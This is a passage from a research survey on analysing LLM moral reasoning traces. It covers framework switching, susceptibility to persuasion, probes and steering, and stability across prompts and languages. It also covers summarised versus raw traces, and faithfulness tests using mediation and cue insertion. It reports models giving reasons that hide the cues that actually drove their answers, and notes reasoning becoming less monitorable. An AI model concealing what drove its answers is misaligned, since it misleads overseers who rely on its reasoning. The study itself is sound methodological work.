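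Huang and colleagues also sorted whole traces into types. In a "funnel", other frameworks come first and utilitarianism dominates the third step, then either stays for the judgment or gives way to another framework. Funnels made up 38% to 41% of traces. Other types include "bounce-back", in which the first framework returns at the end, and oscillation between two frameworks. Trace B fits both bounce-back and the kind of funnel in which utilitarianism gives way, so the share of each type depends partly on which rule takes priority. Because a funnel is defined by its third step, any effect of the "multiple perspectives" instruction would also make funnels more common.

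Among traces that kept one framework, about two-thirds of GPT-5's were deontological, while utilitarianism was the most common framework in Qwen2.5's, at 41.8%. None of the 621 single-framework traces was contractarian, but the models can reason that way. When the researchers told them to use only contractarianism, it had the highest average score in 94.2% of responses, although the dominant framework still changed at 43.3% of transitions.

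### Does switching improve the answer?

Huang and colleagues tested whether models do better with a single framework by giving 100 questions to six OpenAI models under four conditions. They varied whether they asked the model for structured steps and whether they told it which framework to use. "Accuracy" again means agreement with the benchmark's labels.

| | Free choice of framework | One assigned framework |
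|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Structure raised accuracy by 7 percentage points when models could choose their frameworks but made almost no difference when they couldn't. The pattern held for five of the six models. Huang and colleagues conclude that models reason best when they combine several frameworks in an organised way.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this. In the assigned conditions, each model answered every question five times, once per framework, and the table gives the average, which includes frameworks that suit a question badly. If a utilitarian answer matched the label and a contractarian one didn't, assigning a framework would look harmful even if a single well-chosen framework were enough. The free-choice condition also tests freedom to choose, and a model with that freedom can still use one framework throughout.

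In the main data, traces that kept one framework matched the labels 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for traces that switched at every transition. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared traces only within the same model and benchmark, the traces that switched did better by an average of 1.2 points. Switching therefore seems to be only weakly related to accuracy on these benchmarks.

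### Switching and persuasion

Traces that switch frameworks may come from judgments that are easier to change. Huang and colleagues chose 20 traces that had kept one framework and 20 that had switched, half from Llama and half from Qwen2.5. For each trace's question, they showed the model its initial judgment with a persuasive message and asked whether its judgment had changed. They used three messages for each case: a claim that studies favoured maximising overall welfare, an invented consensus of leading ethicists, and an appeal to the suffering of those affected.

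| Message | One framework: judgment changed | Switching: judgment changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about welfare | 40% | 80% |
| Appeal to experts | 95% | 100% |
| Appeal to emotion | 70% | 85% |
| All messages | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the test treats the 60 results in each group as independent when they come from only 20 cases. "Changed" also includes judgments that the model merely modified. Every case received a persuasive message, so the results don't show how often a model would report a change if someone simply asked it to reconsider.

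The difficulty of the question could also explain this. A finely balanced dilemma could lead a model to discuss several frameworks and also make it easier to persuade, even if switching between frameworks has no effect. Repeating the test on several traces for the same question, some that switch and some that don't, would help separate the two explanations.

### Probes and steering

Huang and colleagues then looked for the frameworks inside the two models whose internal activity they could record. For each layer of the network, they trained a probe to predict how the judge had divided its 100 points from the numbers the layer had computed by the end of a step (its hidden state). They measured the error with KL divergence:

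$$D_{KL}(y\,\|\,\hat y)=\sum_f y_f\ln\frac{y_f}{\hat y_f}$$

Here $y_f$ is the share the judge gave to framework $f$ and $\hat y_f$ is the share the probe predicted. A value of 0 means a perfect prediction.

The best probe for Llama used layer 63 of 81 and had an error of 0.123. The best for Qwen2.5 used layer 17 and had an error of 0.137. Always predicting the average division for that step gave errors of 0.159 and 0.165, so the hidden states contain some information about the frameworks beyond the step average. This information is spread widely, as 26 of Llama's layers did almost as well as the best one. It also seems specific to each model, because a probe trained on one and applied to the other did worse than predicting the step average.

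A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so these results don't show that the frameworks influence the verdict. The probe may also be detecting only words such as "duty" or "harm", because the researchers took each hidden state after the model had written the step. Jeong and colleagues compared their mathematics classifier with one that used only the words, which is a much stronger comparison than the step average.

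Steering goes further by changing the hidden state. The researchers calculated the average difference between hidden states from traces that kept one framework and from traces that switched. They then added a multiple of this difference, the vector $v$, while the model was writing:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ means stronger steering. This table shows accuracy on questions where the original trace kept one framework and on questions where it switched frameworks.

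| Model | $\alpha$ | One framework | Switching | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 62.3% | 61.0% | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 | 63.0% | 67.1% | −4.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 64.7% | 64.9% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 54.6% | 51.8% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 64.8% | 61.3% | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 62.2% | 58.3% | +4.0 |

The difference widened for Qwen2.5 and disappeared or reversed for Llama, so there is no consistent effect. It is also unclear how much of the change came from steering, because only the steered runs used compressed versions of the models. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points in both groups, far more than the difference between the groups changed.

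Huang and colleagues also estimated that steering could reduce switching by up to 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen2.5. They got these figures, which they treat as upper bounds, by changing stored hidden states and reapplying the probe, without generating any text. The largest estimates came from layers 6 and 1, far from the layers where the probes were best at identifying frameworks.

### Do readers notice the switches?

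MRC is meant to measure how coherent moral reasoning is. Three annotators each rated 30 traces for coherence from 0 to 100, and 20 of those traces were the same for all three. Their average ratings were almost identical for traces that kept one framework (81.2), traces that switched and returned (81.3), and traces that switched often (81.2). A fair comparison with the LLM judge was possible for only 36 of the 90 ratings. For those, the judge's averages were 92.0, 64.7 and 60.4, in the same order.

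The judge saw the framework labels and was told to rate traces lower if they switched frameworks, so Huang and colleagues don't treat the correlation between its ratings and MRC (0.961) as independent support. In their first submitted version, the correlation was 0.715, but some ratings had been paired with the wrong traces. That version also gave a perfect stability score to 1,987 traces that had switched frameworks. The figures here come from the corrected version.

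The human ratings have problems too. The annotators had instructions to lower their ratings for switches, but their form didn't mark where the switches were. Of their 90 ratings, 35 were exactly 80. Readers may not find switching incoherent, or the form may have been too crude to detect that they do.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence for the step scores behind MRC, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the annotators' scores. But cosine similarity is high whenever both sets of scores spread their points widely across the frameworks. If an annotator divided a step's points 35/25/20/15/5, a judge that gave every framework 20 points regardless of the text would reach 0.89.

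It is also unclear whether MRC should reward keeping to one framework. Traces that did so averaged 0.698, while those that switched often averaged 0.172. A doctor who considers her promise to the patient, then the danger to the children, then what she could justify to each of them would get a low score, though she may be reasoning well.

### Settling on an answer too soon

Besides changing frameworks, a reasoning trace can settle on one side early and use its remaining steps to defend it. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in reasoning about 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a psychiatrist considers training to provide hormone therapy to his transgender patients. This would improve their access to care, but they might become less open with him if he controlled their treatment.

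Each dilemma came with 11 descriptions of a "Character A" who held particular values. Rather than give its own verdict, the model had to say whether that character would find the action acceptable, answering "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". The intended answer is "Yes" if the character puts access to care first, and "Ambiguous" if the character values access and the therapeutic relationship equally. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, reasoning is "successful" if it leads to the intended answer.

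The four reasoning models tested did well on characters who acknowledged both values but put one first, and poorly on characters who valued both equally. GPT-5 gave the intended answer for 95.4% of the first group and only 24.1% of the second. Claude 4 Sonnet did best of the four on the second group, with 51.0%. Traces from Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1 often contained phrases such as "might be acceptable" but still ended in a definite yes or no.

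Successful reasoning contained less backward chaining and verification than unsuccessful reasoning, although both behaviours help models with mathematics and number puzzles. One possible reason is that difficult questions cause both more verification and more mistakes, in which case the verification does no harm.

Unsuccessful reasoning more often showed early commitment, in which a model favoured one side of an ambiguous case too soon, and overcommitment, in which it kept arguing for that side. When a character's values had changed over time, overcommitment meant sticking to the old values. Lee and colleagues describe both patterns as commitment to incorrect judgments, so the link with failure is partly built into the definition. Reasoning that reached the right answer early and stuck to it would not count. To find out whether settling early is harmful, researchers would have to label it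 without knowing whether the answer was right.

The results on changing values fit overcommitment but have another explanation. For characters who used to favour one value and now hold both equally, the reasoning models were 38 to 57 points less accurate on the current values than on the old ones. For characters who considered changing their minds but didn't, the gap was only 4 to 14 points. The models may have stuck to the old values, but the right answer for the first group's current values is always "Ambiguous", which these models seldom gave anyway. Characters who reverse their values completely are a cleaner test, because the right answer for their current values is yes or no.

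The definition of success also assumes that a character's values settle the answer. Three students who didn't know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly on the answers (average kappa 0.985), so the descriptions are clear to human readers. But someone can value two things equally in general and not be torn in a particular case. If the training would help hundreds of patients and slightly strain one relationship, a person who cares equally about access and trust could reasonably answer "Yes".

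Success here means representing someone else's values correctly. A model that gives its own verdict has no character description to check against, so it is unclear whether the same habits would help or hurt.

### Missing people and missing doubts

Reasoning can also go wrong by leaving something out. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, define two such failures:

- **Stakeholder collapse:** the trace names at most one party with a stake in the outcome.
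- **Uncertainty suppression:** the trace doesn't mention anything unknown or hedge at all before committing to an action.

Researchers tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 100 everyday dilemmas. Depending on the model, 14.6% to 30.6% of traces showed stakeholder collapse and 50.0% to 72.3% showed uncertainty suppression when the prompt asked only for step-by-step thinking.

Their alternative, narration-of-thought, prompts the model to reason through a first-person story in five parts. The model introduces a protagonist, lists the people affected and what is at stake for them, follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, states what remains uncertain, and then commits to a decision. As a control, the researchers used a longer standard prompt with instructions to include detail, several perspectives and a statement of uncertainty.

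| Prompt | Stakeholder collapse | Uncertainty suppression |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 14.6–30.6% | 50.0–72.3% |
| Longer standard prompt | 0–3% | 0–14% |
| Narration-of-thought | 0–1.2% | 0.8–24.5% |

Both alternatives nearly eliminated stakeholder collapse. On the two Claude models, 0% and 4% of traces stated no uncertainty under the longer standard prompt, compared with 20% to 25% under narration-of-thought. Cooper and Velásquez emphasise that narration-of-thought led to more named parties and more statements of uncertainty than the longer prompt in three of the four models. But the models were following instructions to write exactly what the researchers counted. Removing the instruction to list stakeholders reduced the number of stakeholders, and removing the one about uncertainty reduced expressions of uncertainty.

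Length also explains some of the difference. Narration-of-thought traces were five to seven times as long as standard ones in most of the models. After the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage over the standard prompt remained for the OpenAI and xAI models but disappeared for the two Claude models.

The counts are uncertain. Two LLM judges gave exactly the same stakeholder count for 55.7% of traces and the same uncertainty score for only 41.2%, and no human raters checked the results. Even small disagreements matter because a single hedge can determine whether a trace counts as suppressing uncertainty.

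A higher count doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning either. In one dilemma, a project manager must decide what to do when a crucial team member falls seriously ill. In the standard trace, the model mentions only the team member. In the narrated trace, it calls her Maya, a name it made up, and adds the rest of the team, a sponsor, customers and others. Naming these people lets the model weigh their interests, but it can list six parties and still base its decision on one.

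These results may help explain the rise of utilitarianism in Huang and colleagues' third step. Asking for several perspectives makes models name many more of the people affected, so the words "multiple perspectives" probably changed what their models wrote at that step. A judge is likely to label a list of what each person stands to lose as utilitarian.

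## Whether patterns hold across prompts, languages and models

A record of a reasoning pattern can help explain a model's verdicts only if the pattern is stable, and the turn to utilitarianism at step three may not be stable. Researchers test stability by changing the prompt, language or model and checking whether the pattern still appears in the same share of traces.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

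In the school-bus record, Secrecy came before Danger in seven of ten traces. If this order is a stable tendency of the model, it should persist through changes that don't alter the moral question. To test this, a researcher can draw ten new samples, replace "had two seizures this month" with "suffered two seizures in the past month", or list "Do not report" before "Report". Individual traces will differ because sampling is random, but the share with Secrecy before Danger should stay about the same.

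A pattern may change for good reason when the facts change. If the patient agrees to stop driving, a model has less reason to discuss danger, and one that kept discussing it as before would seem to be following a formula. Patterns may also change between checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). A pattern that disappears after an update was still a real pattern of the older checkpoint.

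Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, averaged their results over irrelevant changes to the prompt. For each dilemma, they combined three ways of asking the question with two orders of the options and took ten samples of each combination, 60 in all. Averaging keeps one odd wording from deciding the result, but it can hide instability. If a pattern appears in 90% of traces under one wording and 30% under another, the average is 60%, which matches neither. A test of stability should therefore report how often the pattern appears under each wording.

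Stated reasons may be less stable than verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models three times each, with reasoning on and off. Depending on the model and setting, the verdict varied between runs on 0 to 7 scenarios, while the ethical framework the model named for its answer varied on 4 to 22. But a choice among six frameworks has more room to vary than a choice between two verdicts. Madur reports some variation even at a temperature of 0, which should have produced identical answers.

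Ten of Madur's dilemmas came in two wordings. Each model reached the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, though, the 95% intervals extend roughly 20 points either way.

### How many traces a pattern needs

The same problem affects the school-bus pattern. If $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ traces that show a pattern, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true share, with $z=1.96$:

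$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Traces with the pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 224 of 320 | 65% to 75% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

Ten traces are too few to show that the pattern appears in most traces, but fifty are enough. About 320 reduce the margin of error to five percentage points either way. Beyond small samples, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many traces.

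Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. If Secrecy comes first in seven of ten traces under one wording and four of ten under another, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37). A researcher would need about 93 traces for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50%.

More samples from one prompt reduce only random sampling error. A thousand traces on the school-bus question would provide no evidence of how the model discusses a pilot with seizures. Traces on the same dilemma also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 traces from ten dilemmas are not 1,000 independent observations. Resampling whole dilemmas, with all the traces on each one kept together, gives a better confidence interval.

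### The language of the question and of the reasoning

If a pattern changes when a question is translated, that isn't necessarily a fault, even though the facts stay the same. People who speak two languages also judge some dilemmas differently in each.

Models usually reason in the language of the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the input language and the reasoning language separately. They used 847 conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and had language models translate them so that both sets were available in English and Chinese. They told nine reasoning models to think only in English or only in Chinese. In each of the four combinations of input and reasoning language, the models judged whether the person telling the story had acted wrongly.

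Here is how often the model Ernie-4.5 answered "wrong" on the Reddit stories:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

The researchers measured the effect of the reasoning language by averaging the absolute differences within the rows, which gives (21.2 + 26.5) / 2, or about 24 points. The differences within the columns give the effect of the story's language, which is under 3 points. These figures are for Ernie, an extreme case. Across the nine models, the reasoning language had an average effect of 7.16 points on the Reddit stories and 6.88 on the Chinese ones, while the story's language had average effects of 3.46 and 3.34.

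The exact ratio is doubtful. The rates that Li and colleagues list for each model give average effects of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 points on the Chinese ones. The reasoning language still has the larger effect, but the ratio is about 1.6 for the Reddit stories and 3 for the Chinese ones, not 2 for both.

Counting individual verdicts gives a different result from comparing overall rates. Changing the reasoning language flipped 0.56 to 1.15 times as many verdicts as changing the story's language, depending on the model and the set of stories. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an overall rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict on 17.1% of the Chinese dilemmas when only the story's language changed, but its overall rate of "wrong" moved by less than two percentage points.

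Some of these flips might have happened anyway. The researchers ran each combination only once, so they can't tell how many verdicts would change on a rerun. One of the nine models, GPT-OSS, changed 7.7% of its verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas when the reasoning language changed. That is about how often verdicts changed in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study when the same run was repeated.

The instruction may also have done more than set the language, since it told the model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese. On the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie answered "wrong" in 43.6% of cases under the English instruction and 31.5% under the Chinese one. English reasoning can't explain that gap, because Ernie never reasoned in English about these dilemmas, even when told to.

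Nearly all of these results concern verdicts. Li and colleagues collected the traces but measured only their language and length. Chinese traces had about a quarter as many characters as English ones, perhaps partly because a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter. The researchers also had language models rate the moral concerns in each story and calculated how those ratings predicted the verdicts, which describes a value profile rather than a chain-of-thought pattern.

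The researchers give examples of reasons that changed with the language. In one Reddit story, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. With everything in English, a model said that she had violated her brother's privacy. With everything in Chinese, it said that she had acted out of concern for family truth and responsibility. But these reasons come from short explanations after the verdict, and the researchers chose the case because the verdict had flipped. It is still unknown whether the content or order of the traces also changes with the language. Someone could study this by labelling the traces the researchers released.

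### Changes in context

Sauter and Schirmer studied changes to a dilemma that may legitimately affect the verdict. They took 302 dilemmas in which a model has to decide whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They wrote up to three variations of each. One made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with someone close, such as the model's "family".

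Almost all 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Explicit benefits had the largest average effect on the models. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas reacted most to a close relationship (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points).

Whether a model should shift depends on the variation. Saying that the doctor's own daughter rides the school bus adds a new fact, although people disagree about how much a doctor may favour her own child. A vivid description of frightened children adds no new outcome, so a shift is harder to defend. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions. Some of the shift could therefore come from adding any text that favours one side, like the short cues in Blandfort and colleagues' experiments.

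The main results cover only the models' verdicts, because the researchers turned off reasoning in the models that had it. To study reasoning patterns, researchers would have to add the doctor's daughter to the question and check whether Danger then comes before Secrecy in the reasoning traces.

### When "wait" changes its meaning

Labels for form patterns often depend on particular words. When a model writes "wait", an annotator may take it as a sign that the model has noticed a problem. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this sign is in mathematics and whether its reliability changes during training.

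Researchers gave a model the first few steps of a correct solution and, separately, the same steps with one arithmetic error inserted. The model continued both, and a program checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. They repeated this at successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training.

| Checkpoint | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
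|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Suppose one step in ten contains an error. Before reinforcement learning, the chance that there is an error when the model writes "wait" is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.471}{0.1\times0.471+0.9\times0.199}\approx 21\%$$

After reinforcement learning, the chance of an error when the model writes "wait" is about 24%. The absence of the word changes more in meaning, with the chance of an error falling from about 7% before this training to 4% after it. Kou and colleagues recommend calibrating any such marker on the checkpoint that produced the text.

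The effect also depends on the kind of training. "Wait" and similar words remained about as useful as a signal when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on worked examples.

Raw counts are even less comparable. In the version of OLMo-3 trained directly with reinforcement learning, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, but the final checkpoint wrote it 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens at temperature 0.6. Models can also improve without using the word. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that began with models that hardly ever wrote it, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, while the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Most of the models that do use the word learned it from training data, so a model that writes "wait" more often than another may simply have learned from different texts.

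An LLM judge can have the same problem, because its mistakes may differ between checkpoints. In a small check of 60 sentences, one judge found that revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% after reinforcement learning, while human experts found that they rose from 1.3% to 15.9%.

A researcher could corrupt the facts in a moral trace, since it has no arithmetic to corrupt. In the school-bus case, they could insert the false sentence "The patient has agreed to stop driving" into some traces and a true sentence into others, then count how often "wait" follows each. This would measure how well "wait" signals a factual mistake, but not whether it marks real doubt when it comes before a moral consideration.

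### Full traces and summaries

Two models may also seem to reason differently because researchers get different kinds of text from them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and save every token, but the provider of a commercial model decides what text to return.

| Models | Text available | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | Summary only | No text on most recent models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier |
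| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | Summary only | No summary unless the user asks for one |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Full trace | Full trace, if the host follows OpenAI's guidance |

Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a different model writes the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written when GPT-5.5 was the company's main model, describes a similar policy, though users can see how many reasoning tokens the model used. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host those models to return the full chain of thought unless the user excludes it.

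A summary can change every kind of pattern. For example, the full school-bus trace might go from confidentiality to danger, return to confidentiality, then consider an alternative and reject it. The summary might read, "I weighed the danger to the children against the patient's confidentiality." This omits the return to confidentiality and the rejected alternative, and it puts danger first. A researcher who compared this summary with another model's full trace would find differences in content, order and length, even if the two models had reasoned identically.

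On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the returned text are more detailed than the rest. Considerations from the start of the reasoning are therefore more likely to be visible, which could be mistaken for a pattern in the order of considerations. The language study may also include summaries, since Claude Sonnet 4 was among its nine reasoning models and Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an earlier version of its documentation, describes summarised output for the Claude 4 models. If so, Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score for reasoning in the requested language measures the language of summaries written by another model.

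Samway and colleagues asked for a "Scratchpad" in the answer itself, but this may not get around that problem, because several recent Claude models can refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the response.

Models can also differ greatly in how much they reason. At the settings Madur chose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question, GPT-5.5 84 and Qwen3.5-397B 2,639. Thirty-three tokens is about two sentences, so a model may leave out a consideration simply because it wrote so little.

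OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, so even someone with the complete traces may learn less from them. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) describes some experimental models that reason by feeding lists of numbers back into the network instead of writing words, and so leave no readable steps to record.

### What a fair comparison requires

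To compare the school-bus record with one from another model, a researcher needs more information than it contains. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Additional entry | School-bus example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and date of access | Release of 3 March, accessed on 10 March |
| Variations tried, with the share for each | One wording and one order of options; no others tried |
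| Language of the question, language requested for the reasoning, language actually used | English; none requested; English |
| Reasoning setting and average length | Default setting; 140 tokens |
| Kind of text | Full trace |
| Number of questions and traces, with the interval | One question, ten traces; 40% to 89% |
| Marker words used for labelling, with their calibration | None |

The second row shows that this record isn't yet enough to claim the pattern is stable, because the researcher tried only one wording. The fifth row matters most if the other model's provider returns only summaries of its traces. The researcher could then have a language model summarise the ten full traces, and label the summaries in the same way. If Secrecy still comes before Danger in seven of them, summarising is less likely to explain a difference between the two models. If the number drops to three, the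 difference may be due more to summarising than to the models themselves.

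## How to test whether a trace drives the verdict

Full traces, even when collected under many wordings, don't show whether writing them affected the verdict. To find out, researchers use interventions, in which they change the question, the trace or the model's internal state and check whether the verdict changes too.

### What faithfulness means

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the verdict. Readers can easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility, correctness or completeness.

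A trace is plausible if it convinces its readers. Suppose a model recommends reporting any patient who "refuses" something, regardless of the danger. If its trace justifies reporting a bus driver by describing a seizure at the wheel with children on board, the trace is plausible but unfaithful, because the danger didn't affect the verdict.

A correct trace gets its facts and inferences right. If a model recommends reporting the driver because it wrongly inferred that she had already crashed, a trace containing that mistake is incorrect but faithful.

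A complete trace includes everything that influenced the verdict. If the danger to the children and the phrase "refuses to stop" both pushed the model towards reporting, a trace that mentions only the danger is accurate but incomplete.

Researchers disagree about whether an incomplete trace can be faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four criteria: individual steps matter to the answer, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the trace is complete (it includes every critical cause), and the reasoning is sound. They write that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary.

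Zaman and Srivastava treat incompleteness as a separate matter in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They regard some omission as unavoidable compression, because a short text can't include everything that happens in a large network. This disagreement affects how to read several of the results below.

### Two routes from question to verdict

The question can affect the verdict through the trace, by changing what the model writes first, or directly, since it is still part of the model's input. Usually both routes are open, and the same trace about the school bus could come from any of three situations:

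- **The trace produces the verdict.** The model has no settled answer until it writes about the children, and that sentence moves it towards "Report".
- **The trace justifies a verdict already fixed.** The model's internal state favours "Report" as soon as it has processed the question, and this leads it to write reasons for reporting.
- **The trace and the verdict have a common cause.** The words "school bus" make the model write about children and also make it favour "Report", but neither of these affects the other.

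Editing the trace should change the verdict only if the trace helps to produce it. To test whether the trace justifies a verdict the model has already fixed or the two share a common cause, a researcher could push the model's internal state towards "Do not report" before it starts writing. If the model was justifying a fixed verdict, it should write reasons not to report. If the trace and verdict share a common cause, it would still write about the children.

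*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features involved both in writing the reasoning and in predicting the answer. Intervening on these features affected the answer by similar amounts whether or not the model reasoned first. This would fit a common cause behind the reasoning and the answer. But the paper suggests that a model can use such features either through written reasoning or directly, so the text may still contribute to the answer.

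### Calculating the two effects

Suppose a researcher compares the question about the school-bus driver ($q_1$) with one in which the patient drives a delivery van ($q_0$). Let $t$ be a trace, leaving out any sentence that states the verdict, and let $v$ be the verdict "Report". The total effect of changing the van to a bus is

$$TE=P(v\mid q_1)-P(v\mid q_0)$$

The direct effect is the change that remains if the model receives the new question but keeps the traces it would have written for the old one:

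$$DE=\sum_t P(t\mid q_0)\,\big[P(v\mid q_1,t)-P(v\mid q_0,t)\big]$$

The effect through the trace, or mediated effect, comes from changing the traces while the question stays the same:

$$ME=\sum_t \big[P(t\mid q_1)-P(t\mid q_0)\big]\,P(v\mid q_1,t)$$

These invented probabilities divide the traces into those that mention danger and those that don't:

| | School bus | Delivery van |
|---|---|---|
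| Traces that mention danger | 90% | 40% |
| "Report" when the trace mentions danger | 85% | 65% |
| "Report" when it doesn't | 35% | 25% |

The model recommends reporting the bus driver with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, and the van driver with probability 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.41. The total effect is 0.39.

The direct effect is 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.65) + 0.6 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.14. The mediated effect is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.25, so about 64% of the total effect passes through the trace.

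If mentioning danger made no difference to the verdict, the mediated effect would be 0 and the direct effect 0.39. The model would still mention danger more often and recommend reporting more often for the bus, so a reader comparing the two sets of traces could easily conclude, wrongly, that mentioning danger affected the verdict.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses the same split for actions by AI agents, and calculates the mediated effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. As the paper notes, the two parts then add up by definition, so their adding up is no evidence that the measurements are right. The split also depends on the starting point. With the van question held fixed instead, the same change in traces has an effect of 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.25) = 0.20, because in this example danger affects the verdict less when the question is about a van.

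A researcher can estimate these effects by taking traces written for one question, pasting them after the other question, and asking the model for a verdict. A pasted trace may not fit its new question, as when the trace discusses a van and the question is about a bus. The traces that mention danger may also be longer or more urgent than the rest, which could account for part of the difference between 85% and 35%.

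### Measuring verdicts instead of accuracy

The school-bus question has no answer key, so researchers can't judge an intervention by how much it changes accuracy, as they often do in mathematics. Even with a key, an intervention can change the model's answer without changing accuracy, by moving it from one wrong answer to another.

For value-laden questions, researchers can instead compare how often each verdict occurs before and after the intervention. With more than two possible verdicts, a common measure is

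$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_v\left|P_{\text{before}}(v)-P_{\text{after}}(v)\right|$$

Suppose 80% of continuations end in "Report" and 20% in "Do not report". After the researcher deletes the sentence about danger, 60% end in "Report", 20% in "Do not report" and 20% in a refusal to choose. Then $D$ is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the probability has moved from "Report" to refusal.

Random sampling will usually make $D$ greater than 0 even if the intervention does nothing, so the researcher also needs to compare two batches of continuations from the unedited trace. They would need about 80 continuations under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in "Report" from 80% to 60%. They should also measure each trace separately, because opposite changes in different traces can cancel out.

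### Adding a cue

One way to test faithfulness is to add a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they ordered the answer options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one always came in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern on new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models gave detailed reasons for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

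In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger test. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a cue and once with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in total. He counted a cue as having influenced the model if the model's answer changed to the one the cue suggested.

There were 10,276 such cases for the five cues that added text to the prompt. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue. He compared this with a second method that searched for key phrases, then sent only the traces without them to a panel of three language models.

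| Cue | Relied on the cue, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged the cue, per key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
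| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. Young suggests that models are less open about social pressure than about rule-breaking. But the evidence for this depends heavily on the method, since the second method found that traces mentioned the professor's opinion more than any other cue.

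Much of the gap probably comes from the key-phrase search, which accepted any mention of the cue. A trace that mentions the professor but works through the question without relying on the professor's view would still pass. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other, although Young says the relative rankings stayed stable. He used no human labels that could show which method was more accurate.

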